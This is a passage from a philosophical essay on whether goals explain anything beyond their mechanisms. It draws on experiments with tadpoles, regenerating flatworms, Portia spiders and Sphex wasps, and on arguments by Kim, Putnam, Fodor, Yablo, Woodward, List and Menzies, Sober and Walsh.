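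Jones and colleagues used a fairly lenient standard of success. They counted a feature as corrected when it no longer differed significantly from the same feature in untreated tadpoles, and a comparison between groups of this size could easily miss a small defect. Still, the difference between the drugs is too large to dismiss, and it is evidence against the view that tadpoles compare their faces with an inner standard and repair any departure from it. At the least, the ivermectin tadpoles failed to detect the error or to act on it.

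The repair may not need a mechanism of its own. In the recovering tadpoles, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down tissue was much more active, and one for the hormone prolactin slightly more so. The thyroid hormone that drives metamorphosis did not seem to control the repair. This looks like a separate process, but to show substitution, an experimenter would have to disable the process that normally shapes the face and find that the other one took its place.

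### Heads that grow back in barium

Flatworms of the species *Dugesia japonica* lose their heads in barium chloride, which blocks the channels through which potassium passes in and out of cells. In *Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria*, Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues (2019) found that worms left in barium chloride grew new heads that tolerated it. Among other changes, the new heads had more of an ion channel called TRPM. When the researchers blocked these channels, the worms lost their tolerance.

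This is a strong candidate for mechanism substitution. Barium had disrupted the usual way of keeping the cells in electrical balance, and blocking part of the apparent replacement undid the recovery. (The inference assumes that the same treatment would not harm an ordinary head in plain water.)

The list of other changes is less certain, because growing any new head alters gene activity. Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026), in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, point out that the 2019 study did not control for this. They kept 50 worms separately in barium and 35 in plain water. After 23 days they examined 12 worms that had regrown their heads in barium, six intact worms from plain water, and six that had regrown from tail pieces in plain water. The barium worms differed from the intact ones in the activity of 132 of 39,721 genes.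 The worms regrown from tails also differed from the intact ones in 42 of these, which leaves 90 as better candidates for a response to barium itself.

Kapsetaki and colleagues also asked whether different worms find different solutions, which would be another form of multiple realisation. Ten of the 12 barium worms formed one cluster and two formed another. They call this division only suggestive because two worms are so few, but then conclude that there are at least two distinct programs. That conclusion is too confident, especially since the barium worms did not vary significantly more than the intact ones. The sample also excluded worms that had not fully regrown, some of which died, so it would have missed any solutions that failed.

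Nobody has explained how a worm arrives at the right changes. Ashby's machine with 20 switches needed about a million random attempts. If each of the 90 genes could only go up or down, there would be about 10²⁷ combinations, far too many to try in 23 days. It is more likely that the worms have a general response to overexcited cells that also works against barium. Kapsetaki and colleagues tend to describe the worms as solving a new problem from scratch. A general response would be less impressive than that, but it would still be mechanism substitution.

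### Flatworms with two heads

In the barium experiments, the worms regrow the form they had lost, but the same species can also regrow a different form and keep to it. In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, Durant, Morokuma and colleagues cut off worms' heads and tails and put the middle pieces in octanol for three days. Octanol blocks gap junctions, which are channels that let neighbouring cells exchange ions. About a quarter of the pieces grew a head at each end. Most of the others looked normal, as if the drug had not affected them. Durant and colleagues waited until the worms had regrown and cut them again.

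| Worm before the cut | Liquid in which it regrew | Two heads | One head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Octanol | 25% | 72% |
| One head, after octanol | Plain water | 23% | 77% |
| One head, after octanol | Octanol | 24.5% | 75% |
| Two heads, after octanol | Plain water | 100% | 0% |

The worms that looked normal grew second heads in plain water about as often as untreated worms did in octanol, so they were not actually normal. If a quarter of the remaining one-headed worms change at each cut, about 42 out of 100 will still have one head after three cuts. The two-headed worms never changed back by themselves.

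Durant and colleagues found no difference between these one-headed worms and untreated ones in anatomy, the distribution of dividing stem cells or several genes that mark heads and tails. But in the worms that later grew two heads, the voltage across cell membranes near the tail was more like that in a head, though the researchers could measure this only near the surface. They then cut 102 two-headed worms and gave them a drug that changes this voltage. Thirty-four per cent grew back with one head and kept that form through at least four more rounds of cutting. Levin, who led the work, says in Tufts Now's *Researchers reveal bioelectric patterns guiding worms’ regenerative body plan after injury* (2017) that bioelectricity has a "powerful instructive role". The experiment supports him, since changing the voltage changed which form grew.

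Treatments other than octanol also produce two-headed worms. Durant and colleagues note that silencing the genes for three gap-junction proteins does so, and *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* reports the same result for ivermectin, which opens chloride channels, when the chloride level in the solution is one that reduces the voltage across cell membranes. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* reports that in another species, brief octanol treatment produced heads shaped like those of three other flatworm species, although the genome was normal. Genes alone therefore do not determine which form a flatworm grows.

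The outcome changes in these experiments, so they are not examples of route variation, substitution or multiple realisation. They bear on whether a developing animal contains a goal representation. If it does, an experimenter could alter that representation, and the animal would then grow towards a new form and restore it after injury. The two-headed worms come close to showing this, because they regrow both heads after amputation.

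But they could do this without anything that represents a two-headed body. The tissue at each end would only have to stay in a state that makes a head grow there. Babcock and McShea could describe the same voltages as a field. In Durant and colleagues' own model, the "pattern memory" is a signal that passes from head to tail and keeps regeneration reliable, and octanol disrupts it. A damaged signal fits the numbers better than a stored plan does, because a worm with a plan for two heads should grow them every time, while a worm with a damaged signal might well do so a quarter of the time.

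### Spiders with a rule and wasps with a routine

Tarsitano and Jackson (1997), in *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes*, tested *Portia* in 12 set-ups. From a starting platform the spider could see a lure, a dead and dried spider, but it lost sight of the lure once it set off. Only one of two paths led to the lure, and the spiders could tell which.

In later experiments, the spiders' gaze seemed to follow two rules that did not require them to plan the whole route. A spider looking along a horizontal feature that led away from the lure kept turning in the same direction, and where the feature ended, it turned back towards the lure. A gap in a path therefore made the spider look back, so it spent more time looking at the complete path. It usually headed for the path it had looked at most.

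Okasha treats *Portia* as a warning against seeing plans where there are none, and the rules support him. The detours can still count as real route variation, because a single procedure took the spider to its prey by different paths in different surroundings. The rules also suggest that the spider would fail if someone arranged the horizontal features to mislead it.

The rules may also be only part of the explanation. In *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary*, the researchers surrounded the spiders with water and always provided a detour to the lure, sometimes adding a causeway that led directly to it. Spiders that had seen prey more often took the causeway if there was one and the detour if there wasn't. Spiders that had seen pieces of leaf never took the detour. The spiders in both groups could no longer see the lure when they chose, so they must have retained some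 information about whether it was prey or leaf, though not necessarily a picture of it.

The digger wasp *Sphex*, by contrast, has a reputation for inflexibility. In the usual story, a wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to inspect. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside, she drags it back and inspects the burrow again, however many times this is repeated. The wasp in this story is much more persistent than Lee and McShea's bacteria, but she has only one method. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous as an illustration that behaviour can look clever and still be mechanical.

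*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traced the anecdote about a wasp repeatedly inspecting its burrow to observations Henri Fabre made in 1879. The last experimental study Keijzer could find was from 1985, and the results do not support the story's simple message. Fabre himself found wasps that, after two or three repetitions, dragged the cricket in without inspecting the burrow again, so at least some wasps are less rigid than the story suggests. Even the wasps that kept inspecting may not have been behaving stupidly, because something could have entered the burrow while they were fetching the cricket.

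## Whether a goal explains anything that its mechanisms do not

If biologists worked out every step by which a flatworm grows a new head in barium, it is not obvious what calling the new head the worm's goal would add. The same doubt arises about people. Philosophers have mostly argued about it in relation to people, so their answers are easiest to compare using a human case.

A man is walking to dinner at his sister's house. Five footpaths lead there from his gate, taking 20, 25, 30, 40 and 60 minutes. He can see from the gate which paths are under water, and he takes the shortest dry one. His neighbour is going to the same dinner but knows only the 20-minute path.

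| What changes | The man | His neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Arrives in 20 minutes | Arrives in 20 minutes |
| The shortest path floods | Arrives in 25 minutes | Stays at home |
| All five paths flood | Stays at home | Stays at home |
| The sister cancels dinner | Stays at home | Stays at home |

Mechanists such as the philosopher Carl Craver, whom Babcock and McShea quote, explain what a system does by its parts and their activities. They could explain the walk by saying that light from the dry path reaches the man's eyes, cells in his brain fire, his leg muscles contract, and each step takes him closer to the house. Similar accounts cover each of the other four paths and his turning away from the flooded one. Together, these accounts leave no step of any walk for the goal to explain. Babcock and McShea would add a field, but a field is one more physical cause, so adding it would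 still leave nothing for the goal to explain.

### Kim's two arguments

Jaegwon Kim turned this thought into a formal argument about properties that supervene on others. A man's goal supervenes on the state of his brain if the goal can't change unless the brain state does. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, set out Kim's reasoning, which in this case goes as follows:

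1. Suppose the man's goal causes him to walk to the house.
2. His walking is a physical event, so some physical state, presumably of his brain, is sufficient for it.
3. His goal supervenes on that state but is not identical to it.
4. If one property is sufficient for an effect, no other property that supervenes on it can cause the same effect. Kim called this the exclusion principle.
5. The goal therefore does not cause him to walk, which contradicts the first step.

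Some philosophers accept that conclusion. Others, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem*, revise the account of events, properties or causation that the argument relies on.

Kim's other argument concerns multiple realisation. Many philosophers had reasoned that if very different mechanisms can realise the same mental state, that state can't be identical to any one of them, so psychology does not reduce to physics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability*, Kim argued from the same premise that these philosophers must either deny that mental types are genuine properties that make a causal difference or identify them with physical types.

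His best-known example, from 1992, was jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A geologist who happened to test only jadeite would learn nothing about nephrite, so there is no single science of jade. Goals might be similar, since we could study how the woman walks to her office by landmarks and still not know how her blind colleague gets there.

### Pegs, money and a cracked flask

Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that a more detailed explanation can be a worse one. His example was a rigid board with two holes, a circle one inch across and a square one inch wide, and a rigid cubical peg slightly less than an inch wide. The peg fits through the square hole but not the round one. If it is 15/16 of an inch wide, its face measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner, which is too wide for the circle. Someone could in principle calculate every path open to the peg's particles and deduce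 that none leads through the round hole. Putnam thought this would be a terrible explanation, if it was one at all, because it would hide the fact that any rigid peg of that shape would have got stuck.

He was right about the peg, but a mechanist can agree and still explain the man's behavior without goals. The peg's shape is an ordinary physical property, and the peg has no goal. The equivalent explanation for the man would describe his mechanism in general terms, such as "something in him compares the paths and selects the shortest dry one". This description leaves out the individual cells and doesn't mention what he wants.

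A year earlier, Jerry Fodor had defended the special sciences, his term for all sciences except basic physics. He used the example of Gresham's law, roughly the claim that bad money drives out good. Money can be coins, banknotes or strings of shells, so a physical description of everything that has ever served as money would be a long list of things with little in common. Every payment is a physical event, but Fodor concluded that economics can have a law about money even if no single law of physics corresponds to it.

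Kim's jade example is a fair challenge to this, because it would be strange for such different things to obey one law by accident. With money it is no accident, since people choose things that work as money. Similarly, learning and natural selection tend to keep whatever process gets an animal to its food. We can therefore expect animals with different internal mechanisms to find a way around an obstacle, though not to fail at the same obstacles. Kim's argument limits how much a science of goals could cover but doesn't rule one out.

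Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit made a larger concession in 1990, when they accepted that only the lower-level property causes the effect. In one of their examples, a closed flask of nearly boiling water cracks because a molecule hits the glass hard enough to break a bond. The water's temperature doesn't break the bond, but it ensures that some molecule will hit the glass hard enough. If this one had missed, another would soon have cracked the flask. In a program explanation, we cite a property like this, whose presence ensures that some lower-level property will produce the effect. The man's goal explains his arrival in this way if it ensures that some state of his brain will send him down some dry path.

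A goal can ensure very little by itself, though. The neighbour wants his dinner just as much, but he stays at home when the shortest path floods. The man's goal ensures his arrival only together with his knowledge of the other paths and the fact that one of them is dry. Kim need not disagree with any of this, since on Jackson and Pettit's account the goal explains the walk without causing it.

### The pigeon and the red target

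Stephen Yablo wanted to keep higher-level causes. In his example, from 1992, a pigeon has learned to peck at red things of any shade and at nothing else. It sees a scarlet target and pecks. Scarlet was sufficient for the peck, but it seems better to say that the pigeon pecked because the target was red. Yablo's explanation is that a cause should be proportional to its effect, neither too specific nor too general. A cause is proportional if:

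1. the effect would not have occurred if only a more general version of the cause had been present, and
2. the effect would still have occurred if the cause had been present without any particular more specific version of it.

Red meets both conditions. The pigeon would not have pecked at a target that was coloured but not red, and it would have pecked at a red target that was not scarlet. Scarlet fails the first condition because red is more general and would have been enough.

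By this standard, wanting to get to his sister's house is the right cause of the man's arrival. If he had merely wanted to go somewhere, he might have gone to the pub. Wanting to get there by the shortest path is too specific, because on a wet evening he takes another route and still arrives.

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objects that criteria like these can recommend explanations so general that they are almost empty. The pigeon might also peck if somebody offered it food, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its cerebellum. The most proportional cause of pecking would then seem to be "a red target, or food, or a tickle, or a current", which hardly explains why the pigeon pecked when it did. The equivalent explanation for the man's arrival is "he took one of the five paths".

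Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, replies that these causes belong in separate variables because an experimenter can interfere with them separately. A blindfold stops the pigeon from responding to red but not to a tickle, and we can't predict this if we lump the two together. The paths also belong in separate variables, since one can flood while the others stay dry.

Another reason to distinguish the goal from the list of paths is that a man out for a stroll could take one of the same paths to the same house without wanting to see anyone there. "He took one of the five paths" would be true of both men, but only the man with the goal would switch to another of the five if his path turned out to be flooded.

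Woodward also weakens Yablo's conclusion in a way that matters for goals. He thinks the scarlet colour did cause the peck, though saying so leaves out what would happen with other shades. If we add a complete list of the shades that produce pecking, the detailed explanation is as good as the one that mentions only red. Proportionality therefore permits the general description but does not require it.

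### When the details stop mattering

Woodward uses conditional irrelevance to explain what makes a general description good enough. Suppose the higher-level facts affect an outcome, and the lower-level facts, considered alone, do too. The lower-level facts are conditionally irrelevant if changing them makes no difference to the outcome once the higher-level facts are fixed. For example, as long as the target is red, its exact shade does not affect whether the pigeon pecks.

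Conditional irrelevance is a much stronger condition than multiple realisation, which requires only that some different arrangements of the details give the same higher-level fact. For conditional irrelevance, every arrangement compatible with that fact must lead to the same outcome. Woodward admits that complete irrelevance may be uncommon. The molecules of a gas come close, because almost all the arrangements compatible with the gas's temperature, pressure and volume lead to the same large-scale behaviour.

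The man's goal alone does not meet the condition, since his arrival also depends on whether he can walk. But if we fix his goal, his health, his knowledge of the paths and the fact that at least one is dry, then which path he takes is irrelevant to whether he gets there tonight. Which of his brain cells fire first is presumably irrelevant too. The path becomes relevant again if we want to know whether he will be on time for a dinner that starts in 45 minutes, because the longest path takes an hour. *Autonomy generalised*, which builds on Woodward's account, allows for cases like this, where only some lower-level details matter.

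Woodward agrees that a complete lower-level explanation would contain all the information in the higher-level one. But a derivation that exists only in principle is not yet an explanation. Richard Feynman had helped to create the theory that governs electrons, but he said in the mid-1950s that he did not understand superconductivity, and someone still had to show what it depends on.

This answer to the mechanist is sensible and fairly modest. It allows that Dennett's Martians could work out everything we can learn about the man's arrival from his goal, and adds only that most of their calculation would concern details that made no difference to his arrival.

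### When the goal wins and when the brain state does

List and Menzies answer Kim's exclusion argument more directly. On their account, one property causes another if the first makes a difference to the second, which means that in every relevantly similar situation the second is present when the first is present and absent when the first is absent.

They apply this to research by Richard Andersen, whose group recorded single neurons in monkeys' brains. A computer program used the recordings to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and was right 67.5 per cent of the time. The program relied on average firing rates, and many different sequences of firing can give the same average. Suppose a monkey intends to reach for a piece of fruit, and one particular sequence realises that intention. If that sequence had not occurred, another would probably have realised the same intention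 and the monkey would still have reached for the fruit, so it was the intention that made a difference, not the exact sequence.

List and Menzies call such a causal relation realisation-insensitive. They prove that when a goal causes a behaviour, the brain state realising that goal is excluded as a cause exactly when the behaviour would still have occurred in some of the closest situations where the goal took a different physical form. The brain state can also exclude the goal. The monkey might make a very specific movement only when the neurons fire in one sequence, even though other sequences realise the same intention. In that case, the sequence would be the cause of the movement rather than the intention. Both the goal and the brain state can be causes if no other form of the goal was a close possibility and any other form would have failed to produce the behaviour. Whether Kim's principle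 holds therefore depends on the system.

Kim replied that by causation he meant production, which is stronger than making a difference. List and Menzies object that nobody has explained what production is. If it only means being sufficient for the effect, then a man who takes contraceptive pills causes himself not to get pregnant. This is a good objection to equating production with sufficiency, but Kim could require a physical process that leads from the cause to the effect, and no such process links the man's pills to his not being pregnant. Jäger, in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, raises two other objections and doubts that the exclusion principle is false, even if causes are difference-makers.

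List and Menzies's verdict on the monkey also depends on how we imagine the firing sequence being absent. The intention would have survived if the neurons had fired in a slightly different order, but if an experimenter had silenced them with a drug, it might have disappeared too, and the monkey would not have reached for anything. List and Menzies need a reason to count the first situation as closer to what actually happened than the second. Counting it as closer seems right for ordinary variation in a healthy brain, but is less obviously right when we ask what would happen after an injury.

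### Removing the path and removing the goal

The man still gets to his sister's house when the shortest path floods, but he stays at home when she cancels dinner, even though all five paths are dry. This may seem to show that his goal explains his arrival and the mechanism does not.

One problem is that on a dry evening the shortest path does take him to his sister's house. He would still have arrived without that path, but only because he had other routes, and this doesn't make the path he used any less of a cause. Goals can have backups too. If he had also left his umbrella at her house, he might have gone there even without the dinner, and by the reasoning that rules out the path, wanting dinner would not explain his arrival either.

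A more serious problem is that the comparison is unfair to the mechanist. Kim compared the goal with the brain state that realises it, but a footpath does not realise a goal. The mechanist's explanation includes whatever in the man detects the flood and selects another path. If we disabled all of that, he would not arrive, just as he would not if he lost his goal. The flood shows that no single path explains why he arrives reliably, but it leaves open whether his goal explains this any better than the mechanism that selects the path.

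To show that the goal is the better explanation, we would have to keep the goal fixed and change the mechanism that carries it out. Suppose one part of the man's brain keeps his plans in mind this week, and next week, after a minor stroke, another part takes over. If he still gets to dinner by whichever path is dry, his goal predicts his arrival in both weeks, while an account of either part alone predicts it in only one. Route variation produced by a single mechanism is weaker evidence than this kind of mechanism substitution, because the single mechanism covers all the same cases as the goal.

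### Explanations by equilibrium

Many species have about as many males as females. The geneticist R. A. Fisher explained this without tracing the history of any population, and in 1983 the philosopher Elliott Sober used Fisher's argument to illustrate what Sober called equilibrium explanation. Suppose a generation has 20 males and 80 females, who mate at random and have 160 offspring. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so males average eight offspring each and females average two. Parents who produce mostly sons will therefore have more grandchildren, and if this tendency is heritable, males will become more common. If males outnumber females, parents who produce mostly daughters have the advantage instead. When sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, the ratio settles at one to one.

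Sober holds that a causal explanation shows how an event actually came about, whereas an equilibrium explanation shows that it would have come about in any of a wide range of ways. Nahas classes equilibrium explanations as non-causal because the starting sex ratio and the particular pressures that followed are irrelevant, even though causes make the explanation true. This label is open to dispute, because the resources needed to raise a son make a difference to the ratio. If a son took twice as many resources to raise as a daughter, Fisher's reasoning would predict two daughters for every son. Making such a difference is enough to be a cause by the standards of Woodward or of List and Menzies.

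Equilibrium explanation works equally well for the man and for a marble in a bowl, so it gives us no reason to say that he had a goal and the marble did not.

### Goals that explain without being causes

Denis Walsh holds that a goal explains an action because, in the circumstances, the action was needed to reach it. On the ecological account of agency, which Nahas defends and links to Walsh, the causes of the man's walk lie in his body and surroundings, as the mechanist says, but the goal explains why this action occurred rather than another and why it was appropriate. When the first path is under water, taking the second is appropriate if he wants to reach the house, but would be a mistake if he wanted to photograph the flood.

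Nahas acknowledges that explaining behavior by a goal might just be equilibrium explanation, and responds by comparing a ball in a bowl with a mouse looking for cheese at the bottom. The ball can only roll down, whereas the mouse might get scared halfway and jump out. If determinism is true, this particular mouse was always going to do what it did, but Nahas replies that something of its kind, unlike the ball, could still have had a different goal.

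That reply needs refining, because the ball could have ended up elsewhere if someone had tilted the bowl. We can distinguish the man from the ball better by asking what we would have to change to give each a new target, as Flint did about thermostats and marbles. If the man's sister rings to say that dinner is at their mother's house, he will choose a different path from any starting point, although nobody has changed the paths. The ball has no separate state that we could change to redirect it while leaving everything else the same. This test groups thermostats with the man, so it doesn't single out agents in Walsh's sense.

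It also casts doubt on the claim that goals are not causes. The man's wish to go to dinner is a present state, and his sister changed where he went by changing that wish. Walsh's account is more distinctive for organisms such as seedlings, which have no wants, but it is harder to test on them because we can't easily alter the supposed goal to see whether the behaviour follows.

### Outcomes, routes and failures

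These replies suggest that when a system reaches one outcome by varying means, the goal may better explain the outcome, while the mechanism still better explains the route and any failures. This is roughly right, but both claims need qualifying.

A goal explains an outcome well only if it covers cases that the rival mechanism does not. For the *Portia* spider, the goal may not cover any such cases, because the rules that seem to guide the spider's gaze apply to all of its detours.

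The goal often helps to explain the route as well. The man took the second path because the first was flooded and he wanted to get to dinner. A description of his nerves and muscles would explain how he walked along it, but would explain why he chose it only if it also covered what he would have done had the first path been dry. The mechanism is more useful where the goal leaves the choice open. If two paths were equally short and he always took the left one, his wish for dinner would not explain why.

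Failures divide in a similar way. If the man walks to a house that his sister has moved out of, his goal and his outdated belief explain the mistake well. On the evening of the flood, however, he and his neighbour have the same goal and face the same water, but he arrives and the neighbour stays at home. Their shared goal and circumstances can't explain the difference, so the explanation must be that only he knows the other paths. Conversely, if two men know the same paths and only one sets out, a difference in what they want may be the whole explanation.

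### What would decide a case

An investigator first has to specify the outcome she wants to explain, since the answer may differ between arriving tonight and arriving within 45 minutes. She can then change the state she takes to be the goal and leave the means alone. If the system heads for the new end from many starting points and works around obstacles, the outcome depends on that state. Next, she can hold the state fixed and vary the underlying processes. She can leave their details out of the explanation if the outcome stays the same, but she needs the mechanism if it keeps changing.

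Flatworms might allow both experiments. An experimenter could take the two-headed worms that Durant and colleagues produced and put them in barium chloride. If the worms lost both heads and grew two that tolerated barium, the number of heads would not depend on which process kept the cells in electrical balance. Whatever state preserves the two-headed form would then explain that number better than either process does, whether or not we call it a goal. If the worms grew only one head, the result would be harder to interpret, because barium also affects the voltages that help to determine the worm's form and might have erased the two-headed pattern.
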